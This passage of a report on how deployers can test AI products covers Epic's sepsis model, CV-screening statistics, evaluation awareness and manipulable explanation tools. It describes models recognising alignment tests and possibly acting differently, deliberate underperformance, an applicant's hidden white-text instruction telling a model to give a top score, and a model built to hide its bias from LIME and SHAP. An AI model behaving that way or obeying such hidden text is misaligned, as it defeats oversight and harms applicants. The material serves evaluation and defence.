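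Even perfect proof that the bank is receiving the documented model would not show whether the product is any good. If the documented model marks down applicants with career breaks, attestation will confirm only that the bank is receiving that model. The proof may also cover the weights but not the vendor's prompt, which affects how biased the scores are. A model that differs from the documented one may perform just as well. When Gao and colleagues compared services on programming tasks, differences in the text of the answers explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. Abraham and Bucknall have proposed rules for which changes should prompt a company to retest its model, but a bank that has never measured the product's accuracy has nothing to compare a new result with.

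## Testing the vendor's claims on one's own data

Local validation means testing a product on the deployer's own cases and for the deployer's own task. It is worthwhile because a product can perform much worse for a particular customer than the vendor's accuracy figure suggests, even if the vendor reported that figure honestly. The clearest example comes from US hospitals.

### The Epic sepsis model

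Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and patients are more likely to survive it if treatment starts early. In 2018 Epic Systems, the leading seller of electronic health record software to US hospitals, released a model that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. It alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. They compared the model's past scores with the records of 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis.

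Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, according to the trade publication Fierce Healthcare, but the AUC at Michigan was 0.63. The AUC here is the chance that a patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who does not.

The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). It raised alerts in 6,971 hospital stays (18% of the total), but only about 12% of these involved sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case. Clinicians had already spotted most of the cases the model caught. Only 183 were patients who had not received antibiotics in time.

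University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* traces the discrepancy to Epic's definition of sepsis. Epic relied on billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic had in effect built a model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. Singh considered Epic's definition imprecise and not clinically meaningful, though he did not think its analysis was wrong.

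A later study supports his explanation. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* reports that the model was no more accurate than a coin toss when it had only data from before patients received tests or treatment.

Epic disputed the 2021 findings. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had used a "hypothetical configuration" with a low threshold, suitable for a team that wants to check many patients, and had ignored the tuning that hospitals should do first. Epic added that the model would probably have found 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

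The argument about the threshold is weak. Michigan Medicine had adopted that threshold, which was within the range Epic recommended. A higher one would have produced fewer false alarms but missed even more cases, and it would not have changed the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds. Flagging the 183 patients was a real benefit, but the model raised alerts in 38 stays for every such patient.

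Epic also said that its customers could see the model's full formula and inputs. That is more access than customers of a closed language model can expect, but it did not show hospitals that the model would miss two-thirds of their sepsis cases.

The model also performed poorly outside Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies of the model and calculated an average AUC of 0.65. Results varied between hospitals by far more than chance could explain, so the average is a poor guide to how the model will perform at any one hospital. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reported that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

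### How the second version fared

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can retrain on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits and stays at four health systems. The new version beat the old one at every site, and its AUC was broadly in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported.

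| Health system | AUC | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The thresholds are the most useful figures for another deployer. If Michigan copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases, and perhaps far fewer. Likewise, the hypothetical bank should not accept a threshold just because it worked for the vendor's other customers.

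All four health systems had retrained the model before using it, so the study does not show how it performs without retraining. The study also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises that early scores are unreliable without one. At Michigan they made up 30% of all sepsis cases, and a buyer who sees only the AUC would not know that the model does not help these patients.

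In August 2025, Epic told the researchers that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new version. More than 100 organisations were still using the original, four years after the Michigan study.

### Planning a test

The bank should begin by turning the vendor's claim into one that a test could prove wrong. No result could contradict "accurate and fair". A better claim would be that at least 95% of the applicants whom recruiters consider qualified will score above the cut-off. (This pass mark and the other figures for the bank are invented.)

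The organisation should write down the pass mark and the method of measurement before it sees any scores, because choosing the measure afterwards can make the same product look excellent or mediocre. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts. Its AUC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three established definitions of sepsis they used. The AUC also depends on the unit of counting. At Emory, in the four-site study, it was 0.90 when the researchers counted each patient's visit once, but 0.76 when they counted every score separately.

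The plan should also cover uncertain results. If 6 of 200 qualified applicants score below the cut-off, the observed rate is 3%, which meets the bank's target of no more than 5%. But the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4% to 6.4%. The bank should decide in advance whether to accept such a result or test more CVs.

The test cases should be a random sample of recent applications, including those with scanned pages, career breaks or foreign qualifications. A sample of people the bank hired would be easier to collect, but it would leave out the qualified applicants whom recruiters overlooked. If a group is small, the bank can add extra CVs from it to make the comparison between groups more reliable. CVs that the product can't read should count as failures rather than be left out of the results. The bank also needs to confirm that data protection law lets it use past applications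 this way, and that its contract allows testing.

Next, two recruiters should rate each CV against the job advert without seeing the product's score or what happened to the applicant, and a third should settle disagreements. For 400 CVs at five minutes each, the first two ratings would take about 67 hours. Using the bank's past shortlisting decisions instead would save this time but repeat Epic's mistake, because a product that copied the recruiters' past oversights would get a perfect score.

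Recruiters must not see the scores, because they might follow them and make the product look more accurate than it is. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their study, where alerts may have prompted clinicians to order the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers then used to identify sepsis.

The bank should report how often the two recruiters agreed. If they agreed on only 80% of CVs, it would be unreasonable to expect the product to match their verdicts on 95%. Even careful ratings measure only what recruiters think of a CV, which is an imperfect guide to who would do the job well.

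The bank then has to run the CVs through the whole product, including the vendor's prompt, the software that extracts text, the bank's own job adverts and the cut-off it intends to use. A test of the underlying language model alone would miss errors in any of these parts.

The hospitals in Massachusetts tested their model this way without putting anyone at risk. For more than five months in 2024, it scored their patients every 15 minutes, but clinicians did not see the scores. Dutta and colleagues had trained the model on records from early 2023, so none of the test cases were in its training data. They reviewed 35 patient records by hand to check that their software identified sepsis correctly, and they reported results by sex, race, ethnicity and type of hospital. With one threshold and the definition of sepsis used in training, the model caught 82% of cases and flagged about nine patients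 for each one who had sepsis. The hospitals could then decide whether this was good enough before any clinician relied on the model.

The bank could run a similar silent trial for one recruitment round. The product would score every application while recruiters worked as usual, so nobody would lose a job because of a software error.

### Comparing two groups of applicants

Suppose the bank runs 200 applicants from each of two ethnic groups through the product. It shortlists 60 from one group (30%) and 45 from the other (22.5%), a gap of 7.5 percentage points. The standard error of this gap is

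√(0.30 × 0.70 / 200 + 0.225 × 0.775 / 200) ≈ 0.044, or 4.4 percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured gap, which here is about -1 to 16 points. If the bank repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true gap. This interval includes both zero and a very serious disparity, so the test is inconclusive. The bank could truthfully report that it found no statistically significant difference, but it would be wrong to treat this as evidence that the product is fair.

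With 1,000 applicants per group and the same shortlisting rates, the standard error falls to 2.0 points and the interval runs from about 4 to 11 points. This is good evidence of a gap, though its size is still rather uncertain. The interval narrows with the square root of the sample size, so halving the width takes four times as many applicants. This test needs no recruiter ratings, so a larger sample costs little beyond the vendor's processing fee.

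A gap between groups of real applicants does not prove that the product discriminates, because the groups may differ in qualifications. The bank can limit the comparison to applicants whom recruiters rated as qualified, but that makes the sample smaller.

Paired CVs avoid this problem and need fewer cases. Suppose the bank takes 200 CVs and makes two versions of each, which differ only in signs of ethnicity. Forty CVs pass in both versions, 20 pass only in the first and 5 pass only in the second. The pass rates are again 30% and 22.5%, but the standard error is now

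√(20 + 5 − (20 − 5)² / 200) / 200 ≈ 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points.

The interval is about 3 to 12 points, so 200 CVs are enough to detect the gap. Comparing each CV with itself makes the result more precise because differences in qualifications cancel out. But a paired test detects only a reaction to the details that the bank thought to change. It would miss a product that marked down applicants from a university attended mainly by one group. The comparison of real applicants might reveal this, so it makes sense to do both.

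A bank that compares many groups may also find some gaps by chance. If it makes ten independent comparisons and none of the gaps is real, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look statistically significant. The bank should choose its most important comparisons before testing and check any surprising result with new CVs.

### What a perfect result proves

Suppose the bank looks for a serious error, such as the product reading two columns of a CV as one and rejecting the applicant because of the jumbled text. It finds none in 300 randomly chosen applications.

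If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The test rules out rates much above 1% with 95% confidence, but not a rate close to 1%, which would mean about 120 failures a year among the bank's 12,000 applications.

This limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests. To bring it down to 0.1%, or 12 applications a year, the bank would need about 3,000 tests without a failure. It could run that many tests if a computer can detect the error, but probably not if a recruiter has to read each CV.

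### How many hospitals test their models

Local testing has become more common in US hospitals. In the American Hospital Association's 2024 survey, 71% of hospitals that used predictive AI reported evaluating most or all of their models for accuracy, and 57% reported doing so for bias. The figures for 2023 were 61% and 44%, according to a University of Minnesota research brief.

Hospitals described their own practices in these surveys, so the true rates may be lower. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* reports that the 2024 survey also counted evaluations that used data from the hospital's wider health system. A small rural hospital could therefore answer yes because a large teaching hospital in the same group had tested the model. That test would be weak evidence of how well the model works at the rural hospital, given how much the sepsis model's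 performance varied between sites.

Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports from the 2023 data that hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them than hospitals that relied on vendors. The researchers behind that analysis think this is because building and testing a model take similar skills. This is unfortunate because a hospital that buys a model knows less about it and has more to learn from a test. Hospitals also tested less when the model did administrative work such as billing, perhaps because they wrongly assumed these uses carried little risk. A bank might make the same assumption about recruitment software.

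Dutta and colleagues tested the second version of Epic's model by comparing its scores with patients' records, even though it is considerably more complex than the first. An editorial published with the 2021 Michigan study had warned that more complex models might make local validation impossible, which now looks too pessimistic. But the test required people who could extract and label data from almost 200,000 visits and stays, and many small hospitals don't have such staff.

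These surveys of testing cover predictive models, but generative AI is growing fastest. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share in 2024. The most common use was software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. Testing such a product is harder than testing a risk score because a draft can be partly right, so someone has to decide which omissions and errors count as failures.

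### Why published scores can be too high

Benchmark scores in model cards may be too high because a model can answer from memory any questions that were in its training data, which researchers call contamination. Suppose a model can answer 70% of questions it hasn't seen. If a fifth of a benchmark's questions were in its training data and it gets all of those right, it will score 76% (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 70). A competitor that can answer 74% of new questions but has seen none of the benchmark would appear worse. A developer can contaminate a test without meaning to, and removing exact copies from the training data leaves translations and paraphrases in place. Outsiders can rarely measure the effect because they cannot search the training data.

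The bank's own applications avoid this problem even if an applicant has posted a CV online, because the recruiters' new ratings exist only in the bank's files. The bank should not send the vendor these ratings. Each test sends the CVs to the vendor and perhaps the developer, so the contract should stop them from using the CVs for training. The bank should also keep some CVs back for a later test, because if the vendor adjusts the product until it does well on the CVs it has seen, those CVs no longer show how it will treat new applicants.

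In a recent German project, Dalerci and colleagues combined private data with tests of local knowledge. They built six of their nine sets of language tasks themselves and did not publish them. They also asked 39 models how German parties had answered official questionnaires before four federal elections. The best models were right about 67% of the time, while answering "agree" to every question would have scored 47.5%. The small GPT-4o Mini tied for first place with the much larger DeepSeek R1, and European models did no better than American or Chinese ones.

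A public body that chose a model for its size or its European origin could therefore have ended up with one that did this task poorly. The parties' answers are public, so some models had probably seen them in training, but this matters less in a test of factual knowledge than in a test of judgement about new cases. The researchers tested models rather than finished products, so an agency would still have to test any chatbot that a vendor built on one of them.

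### What a deployer's test cannot show

A deployer's own tests will usually miss rare failures. A fault that affects one application in 5,000 would harm two or three of the bank's applicants each year, and a test of 300 applications would miss it 94% of the time. The bank is more likely to discover it through complaints and regular checks of rejected CVs.

Ordinary test cases also provide almost no evidence about deliberate attacks. An applicant could use white text on a white page to tell the model to give their CV the highest score. Past applications may contain few such tricks, or none that work on this product. Attackers choose their inputs and share what works, so they could succeed more often than the failure rate in a random sample suggests. The bank can try some known tricks, and outside auditors can attempt more.

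A test also does not cover later versions of the product or later conditions. Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that sepsis alerts rose significantly when the pandemic began, even though hospitals had fewer patients after cancelling planned operations. The patients they did have were different from those they had before. The bank could have a similar problem if it started recruiting for a new kind of job, or if most applicants began to write their CVs with AI.

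### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, and the most advanced models now suspect tests very often. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends, often by giving it an opportunity to misbehave.

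This does not mean that the model behaved differently in 96% of cases. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites some evidence about behaviour from Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic found that in 43% of audit transcripts, signs inside the model linked its awareness of a test to a specific choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

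Earlier evidence was more reassuring. A summary by the law firm CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), reports that the institute had found that models could deliberately underperform when prompted to, but it had no evidence that they did so spontaneously. That finding is now a year old and predates models such as Mythos 5.2.

The 96% figure probably matters little to the bank. It comes from tests that look for misconduct, which often involve unusual situations. A CV from last year's applications reaches the model through the same product and with the same instructions as a new one, so the model has almost no way to tell them apart and can hardly behave differently when tested.

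Artificial test cases need more care. A CV that opens by stating the applicant's race and gender, as in some published fairness tests, may look like a test of bias, and a model might treat it more carefully than a real application. The bank can reduce this risk by signalling race and gender subtly and realistically, and by mixing the test CVs with real ones during a silent trial. Karvonen and Marks found that bias reappeared when they added realistic details to their prompts, which is a good reason to take these steps, although they did not show that the models had recognised the simpler test.

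Evaluation awareness matters much more for an AI agent that can send emails, change records or run software. The deployer worries that the agent will, on rare occasions, misbehave when it has the opportunity. A test for this has to create such an opportunity, which may look artificial to the agent. A good result is weak evidence of how the agent will behave in real work, so the deployer should rely more on restricting what the agent can do and checking what it has done.

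## Explaining the outputs of scoring models

A scoring model turns a set of inputs, such as income and past debts, into a number that helps someone decide on a loan, a job application or a patient's place in the queue. A deployer's own tests can show how often the number is wrong, but not why one applicant scored 45 and another 70. Explanation methods are meant to give the reasons for a score. They are useful for finding errors, but they are weak evidence that a model is fair, and a dishonest vendor can manipulate them.

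The hypothetical bank's product uses a language model that writes its own reasons, which raises separate problems. So suppose that a rival vendor offers the bank a more conventional model, which scores applicants on facts from a form, such as years of experience and qualifications. (All scores for this model are invented.)

### What the explanation is for

A rough explanation is good enough for someone looking for errors, because they can test what it suggests. If it suggests that an applicant's postcode raised the score, the bank can change the postcode and run the model again. Checking a false lead takes only a few minutes.

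A rejected applicant needs the reasons for their own rejection. Explanations that are right for 95% of applicants would still mislead the other 5%, some of whom might spend a year earning a certificate that makes no difference. The reasons also have to cover the whole decision, including the cut-off score and anything a recruiter did.

Fairness claims are about groups, so explanations of single decisions are poor evidence for them. If the application form does not ask about ethnicity, no explanation will list it as a factor, even if the model marks applicants down for speaking a language that mostly one ethnic group speaks. To assess fairness, the bank needs the group comparisons and paired applications from its own tests. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) similarly concludes that an audit of after-the-fact explanations cannot certify a model as fair.

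### Models that people can read

Some models need no separate explanation because a person can follow the whole calculation. In a scorecard, for instance, an applicant might get 10 points for each year of experience, up to five years, and 20 for a relevant qualification, and need 50 to pass. Someone with two years and the qualification scores 40, and can see that one more year would be enough. Banks have long used such scorecards for lending.

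Other readable models include decision trees, which apply a series of yes-or-no tests, and generalised additive models, which calculate each input's contribution separately and add the results. Readability also depends on size, since nobody can follow a tree with thousands of branches.

A readable model meets the first two needs well, because its own rules explain its outputs. Judging whether the model is fair takes more than reading those rules. The bank could see a rule that deducts points for career breaks, but would still need data on its applicants to learn how many more women than men the rule excludes.

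### How SHAP divides a score

For models that nobody can read, the usual approach is to change the inputs and watch the output. SHAP, one of the most widely used tools, gives each input a share of the score. It uses the Shapley value, which economists developed for dividing the earnings of a group among its members. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, give the formula for the share of feature i:

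φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, v(S) is the score when the model has only the features in the set S, and the sum covers every set S that leaves out feature i. SHAP adds the features one at a time, measures how much adding feature i changes the score, and averages that change over every possible order.

Suppose the model gives an applicant a score of 40 with neither experience nor a degree, 60 with experience only, 50 with a degree only and 90 with both. Experience adds 20 points if it is added first (from 40 to 60) and 40 if it is added second (from 50 to 90), which averages 30. The degree adds 10 points if it is added first and 30 if it is added second, which averages 20. The two averages add up to 50, the difference between 90 and 40.

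Without the experience, the applicant's score would fall by 40 points, to 50, though an applicant could easily misread this result as meaning it would fall by 30. Experience and the degree together add 20 points more than they would separately, and SHAP splits that bonus equally between them.

With 20 features there are more than a million sets, so software for most models estimates the values from a sample.

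### The baseline and correlated inputs

The shares depend on the baseline, which defines what "neither feature" means. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists several common baselines, including zero for every input, the average of the population and a sample of the training data. In the example, the baseline was an applicant with no experience and no degree. If the vendor instead compares everyone with an applicant who has a degree but no experience, the starting score is 50, experience receives 40 and the degree receives nothing. Both explanations are mathematically correct for the same model and applicant.

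Correlated inputs cause a different problem. Take a model that ignores degrees and gives 90 to anyone with experience and 40 to everyone else. Half the applicants have both experience and a degree, and half have neither, so the average score is 65. There are two common ways to calculate the score when an input is missing:

- The software can fill in the missing input from applicants chosen at random. Experience then receives 25 points and the degree none, which is true to how the model works. But the software has to score people with a degree and no experience, and no such applicants exist.
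- It can use only applicants who match the known inputs. Knowing that someone has a degree now reveals that they have experience, so each feature receives 12.5 points, even though the model never looks at degrees.

Sarpong and Commey point out that these methods agree only when the inputs are independent of each other, which facts about people rarely are. The matching method might help the bank notice that an input stands in for ethnicity, but it would be a bad way to tell an applicant what the model used. Neither method shows what would happen if the applicant earned a degree, because that depends on what else would change.

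### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have altered the decision, such as "with one more year of experience, you would have passed". It is easy to understand, and it reveals little about the rest of the model. It is also easy to check, because anyone who can run the model can make the change and see whether the decision differs.

The main weakness of counterfactual explanations is that many can be true at once. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 25-year-old who earns €25,000 and is refused. The decision would change if this person were 35 and earned €65,000, were 60 and earned €80,000, or were 70 and still earned €25,000. Some software would choose the last because it changes the fewest facts, but it is useless as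 advice.

A company can also choose the explanation that suits it. In another of the paper's examples, a lender tells a rejected woman that she needed €10,000 more income and two more years of work. This explanation is true, but it leaves out that she would also have been accepted if she had been a man.

Advice that was accurate when given can become outdated. If the vendor changes the model or the bank raises its cut-off, an applicant who gains the recommended extra year of experience may be rejected again.

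### A biased model that looked harmless

LIME and SHAP need only black-box access to a model. To explain a model's answer about one person, LIME makes many slightly altered copies of that person's record, gets the model's answer for each, and fits a weighted sum that matches those answers near the original record. It then presents the weights as the explanation. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that someone can build a discriminatory model that these tools fail to expose.

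Many of the altered records do not resemble any real person. The researchers trained a detector to recognise them, and built a model that decided purely by race or gender when a record looked real and by a harmless feature when it looked artificial. LIME and SHAP therefore mostly received outputs based on the harmless feature. The table shows the results with one harmless feature.

| Data | Model's real basis | LIME ranked the harmless feature first | SHAP ranked the harmless feature first | Decisions of the SHAP version that matched the fully biased model |
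|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,172 criminal defendants | Race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| 1,994 US communities | Race | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| 1,000 German loan applicants | Gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

As the last column shows, the version that deceived LIME matched the biased model every time, but the version that deceived SHAP did not. Its detector mistook some real people for artificial records, so the model applied the harmless rule to them. SHAP was also harder to fool when the model used two harmless features, which together hid race in only 67% of cases for defendants and 71% for communities.

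The researchers built these models themselves, so the experiment is evidence that the deception is possible, not that vendors practise it. The models still discriminated against real people, and a simple comparison of their decisions for real men and women, or for real Black and White defendants, would have revealed an enormous gap.

### Explanations that disagree

Explanations can also mislead unintentionally. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at work, and 21 said they had often seen different methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One interviewee had seen two tools disagree about whether a past bankruptcy counted towards or against a loan refusal.

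The researchers then ran six methods on four datasets. For a neural network that assessed defendants on seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. The methods disagreed more for a model that classified news articles using words as features. But LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which regions of an image mattered.

When researchers showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked how to resolve the conflict, 86% of the answers amounted to either an arbitrary rule, such as preferring a favourite method, or not knowing.

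Explanation methods can disagree even when none of them is faulty. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which explanation is correct is usually a mistake, because each method defines importance differently. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it does little to reassure an applicant whose stated reason for rejection depends on which software the vendor installed.

Hwang and colleagues took a model that predicts whether someone earns over $50,000 and changed only how the explanation software represented age, grouping it into 12 bands. For one person, age fell from the most important feature to the fifth, although the model was the same. On a second dataset, putting White and Black people in one category reduced the apparent importance of race to almost zero. Analysts routinely group data like this for innocent reasons, so an auditor would have trouble recognising when it was done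 to manipulate the explanation.

The typical effect may be smaller. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared explanations of 120 cases before and after grouping numerical inputs. With three groups, a median of about 5% of SHAP's total attribution moved, enough to reorder features in the middle of the ranking, but the top features stayed the same. With five or more groups, grouping changed LIME's explanations no more than rerunning LIME did, so LIME looks stable under grouping only because its explanations vary so much between runs. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also found SHAP more stable than LIME in its own tests.

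Changing the model can alter the explanation even if the decisions stay the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied the same explanation method, SHAP, to models whose predictions agreed and found that different types of model still received different explanations. If the rival vendor replaced a decision tree with a neural network, the bank's test of who passes might detect no change, even though the reasons the bank gives applicants had changed.

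The deception from 2019 still works too. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated it and found that a standard measure of explanation quality sometimes scored the false explanation above the true one. A new measure from the same researchers always scored the true one higher. This is promising, but other researchers have not yet tried to design a model that defeats it.

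### The case for using readable models instead

In 2019 Cynthia Rudin argued that organisations should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. As Slack and colleagues summarise her case, explanations added afterwards may not be faithful to the model, and they present correlations rather than the model's original calculation. A readable model avoids this risk because people can read its calculation directly, without a separate explanation that could differ from it.

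The most common argument for using complex models instead of readable ones is that they are often more accurate. Krishna and colleagues give this as the reason for so much interest in explaining them. If an opaque model rejected 50 fewer qualified applicants a year than a readable one, a bank would have a good reason to prefer it. But the size of the advantage depends on the task, and a vendor can measure it by training a readable model on the same data and comparing the two.

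Readable models may also give people false confidence. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at noticing and correcting the models' mistakes. According to research cited by Slack and colleagues, bias can be hard to detect even in a completely transparent model, because innocent-looking inputs can be correlated with race or gender.

These points are reasons to test readable models as well, but they do little to defend opaque models, which have the same problem with correlated inputs. The reply about accuracy is stronger for text and images, where a short list of rules usually performs badly. A vendor could use a language model to extract facts from a CV and then score those facts with a scorecard, but the bank could read only the scorecard.

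Rudin's position seems right as a default for a model that computes a score from a few dozen facts on a form. The vendor should have to show that an opaque model is enough of an improvement to justify less reliable reasons for its scores.

### Rights to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer when it uses a high-risk system to make a decision that significantly affects them. The right applies if the person considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. For a rejected job applicant, a SHAP chart alone would not be enough, because it would not show that recruiters never read CVs that score below the cut-off.

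This right was due to start on 2 August 2026, but it is unclear whether it already applies. The July amendment postponed the rules for recruitment systems to December 2027. However, according to *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, the amendment kept the Act's general start date and delayed only certain duties and types of system. The bank should be ready to answer requests now.

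The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people a right to an explanation of fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. This probably covers a rejection that follows from a low score without anyone reading the application. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union set out what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. The information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested that her credit was very good.

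The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. The court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be sufficient. This resembles a counterfactual explanation, but a company that chose a counterfactual to hide the main reason would struggle to argue that it had described the principles it actually applied.

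Dun & Bradstreet had claimed that its method was a trade secret. The court held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. A country cannot have a rule that trade secrets always prevail. The bank's contract should therefore oblige the vendor to hand over this information if an authority or court asks.

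In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. A lender can't just tell an applicant that their score was too low. Under the official commentary, the reasons must also describe the factors the lender actually considered. These rules cover credit, so they would apply to an American bank's loans but not to its recruitment.

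The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, stated in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that the duty to give applicants reasons had no exception for complex algorithms. It added that lenders who rely on after-the-fact explanations must be able to validate them, which might be impossible for some models. In May 2025 the bureau withdrew this circular and 66 other guidance documents. According to the consumer group NCLC in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the withdrawal notice did not dispute the documents' content. The withdrawal did not change the Act or the regulation, so lenders must still give applicants specific and accurate reasons.

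### When the vendor supplies the explanation tool

If the rival vendor's product comes with its own explanations, the bank depends on one company for both the score and the reasons for it. The bank can still check several things with black-box access.

| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Request the explanation several times for the same application | Whether the reasons are stable | Whether they are true |
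| Add up the contributions | Whether they account for the score | Whether the baseline and groupings are reasonable |
| Make the change that a counterfactual describes | Whether the decision really changes | Whether the vendor withheld a more revealing counterfactual |
| Change an input that the explanation ranks highly, then one that it ranks low | Whether the model responds roughly as the explanation implies | How the model responds to other combinations |
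| Change only a sensitive detail, such as gender | Whether the tool misses a factor that affects the score | Whether other inputs stand in for that detail |

The weakest check is whether an explanation's contributions add up to the right decision. When Hwang and colleagues regrouped the race categories to hide race's importance, at least 98% of the explanations still passed this check.

Establishing that the vendor has not selected its explanations is much harder. Hinns and colleagues simulated a company that claimed to choose the counterfactual with the fewest changes but secretly avoided any that mentioned sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor had the model, the code and the random seeds. Every explanation in the first 10 cases was consistent with the company's claim, but eight in the first 100 cases were not.

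If 8% of cases reveal the selection, an auditor who checks 10 random cases has a 43% chance of missing it (0.92¹⁰), while one who checks 36 has about a 95% chance of catching it. The auditor must be able to generate the alternatives to do this. Hinns and colleagues consider detection infeasible in almost all realistic situations if the auditor has only the finished explanations. Even with full access, the auditor could not tell whether the company had tried several explanation methods and disclosed only the one it liked.

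They therefore recommend fixing the procedure in advance rather than trying to detect manipulation later. The bank's contract could specify the explanation method, the baseline, how the software groups inputs, the rule for choosing among counterfactuals and the random seed. The vendor should have to announce any change to these, as it would a change to the model.

The bank can also run its own copy of LIME or SHAP if the contract allows enough queries. The vendor then no longer controls the settings, but the model could still detect artificial records and score them differently. If the score changes when only an applicant's gender is changed, but the vendor's tool does not list gender as a factor, the bank should stop using that tool's reasons in letters to applicants, however well the tool does on the other checks.

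## Explaining the outputs of language models

The CV-screening product that the hypothetical bank is considering returns a score with a short written reason. An applicant might get a score of 45 with the reason "limited experience of managing a team". The reason is more text from the same model, rather than a record of how it reached the score. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word from the text so far. When the vendor prompts it for a reason, the model predicts words that would plausibly follow, and this process does not require it to identify which parts of the CV affected the score. The reason may still be correct, but the bank can check it only by comparing it with the model's behaviour.

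### Four kinds of explanation

The simplest kind of explanation is one the model writes after its answer. If the product generates the score first, the explanation cannot have influenced it, and the model may just be justifying a number it has already given. The bank should ask the vendor whether the score or the explanation comes first.

Many models also write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model predicts its answer partly from this text, so the text can affect the answer. The text can also leave out other things that affected the answer.

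Many services show a summary of the reasoning instead of the full text. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons developers keep the full text private: competitors could use it to train their own models, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer does not. But summarising adds another step at which facts can be lost. If the full reasoning mentioned an applicant's nationality and the summary didn't, a bank checking the summary would see nothing wrong.

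A model may cite sources, such as a web page or a line in the CV. A reader can check that the source exists and supports the claim. This catches invented facts, but it does not show that the cited line determined the score.

### Experiments with planted hints

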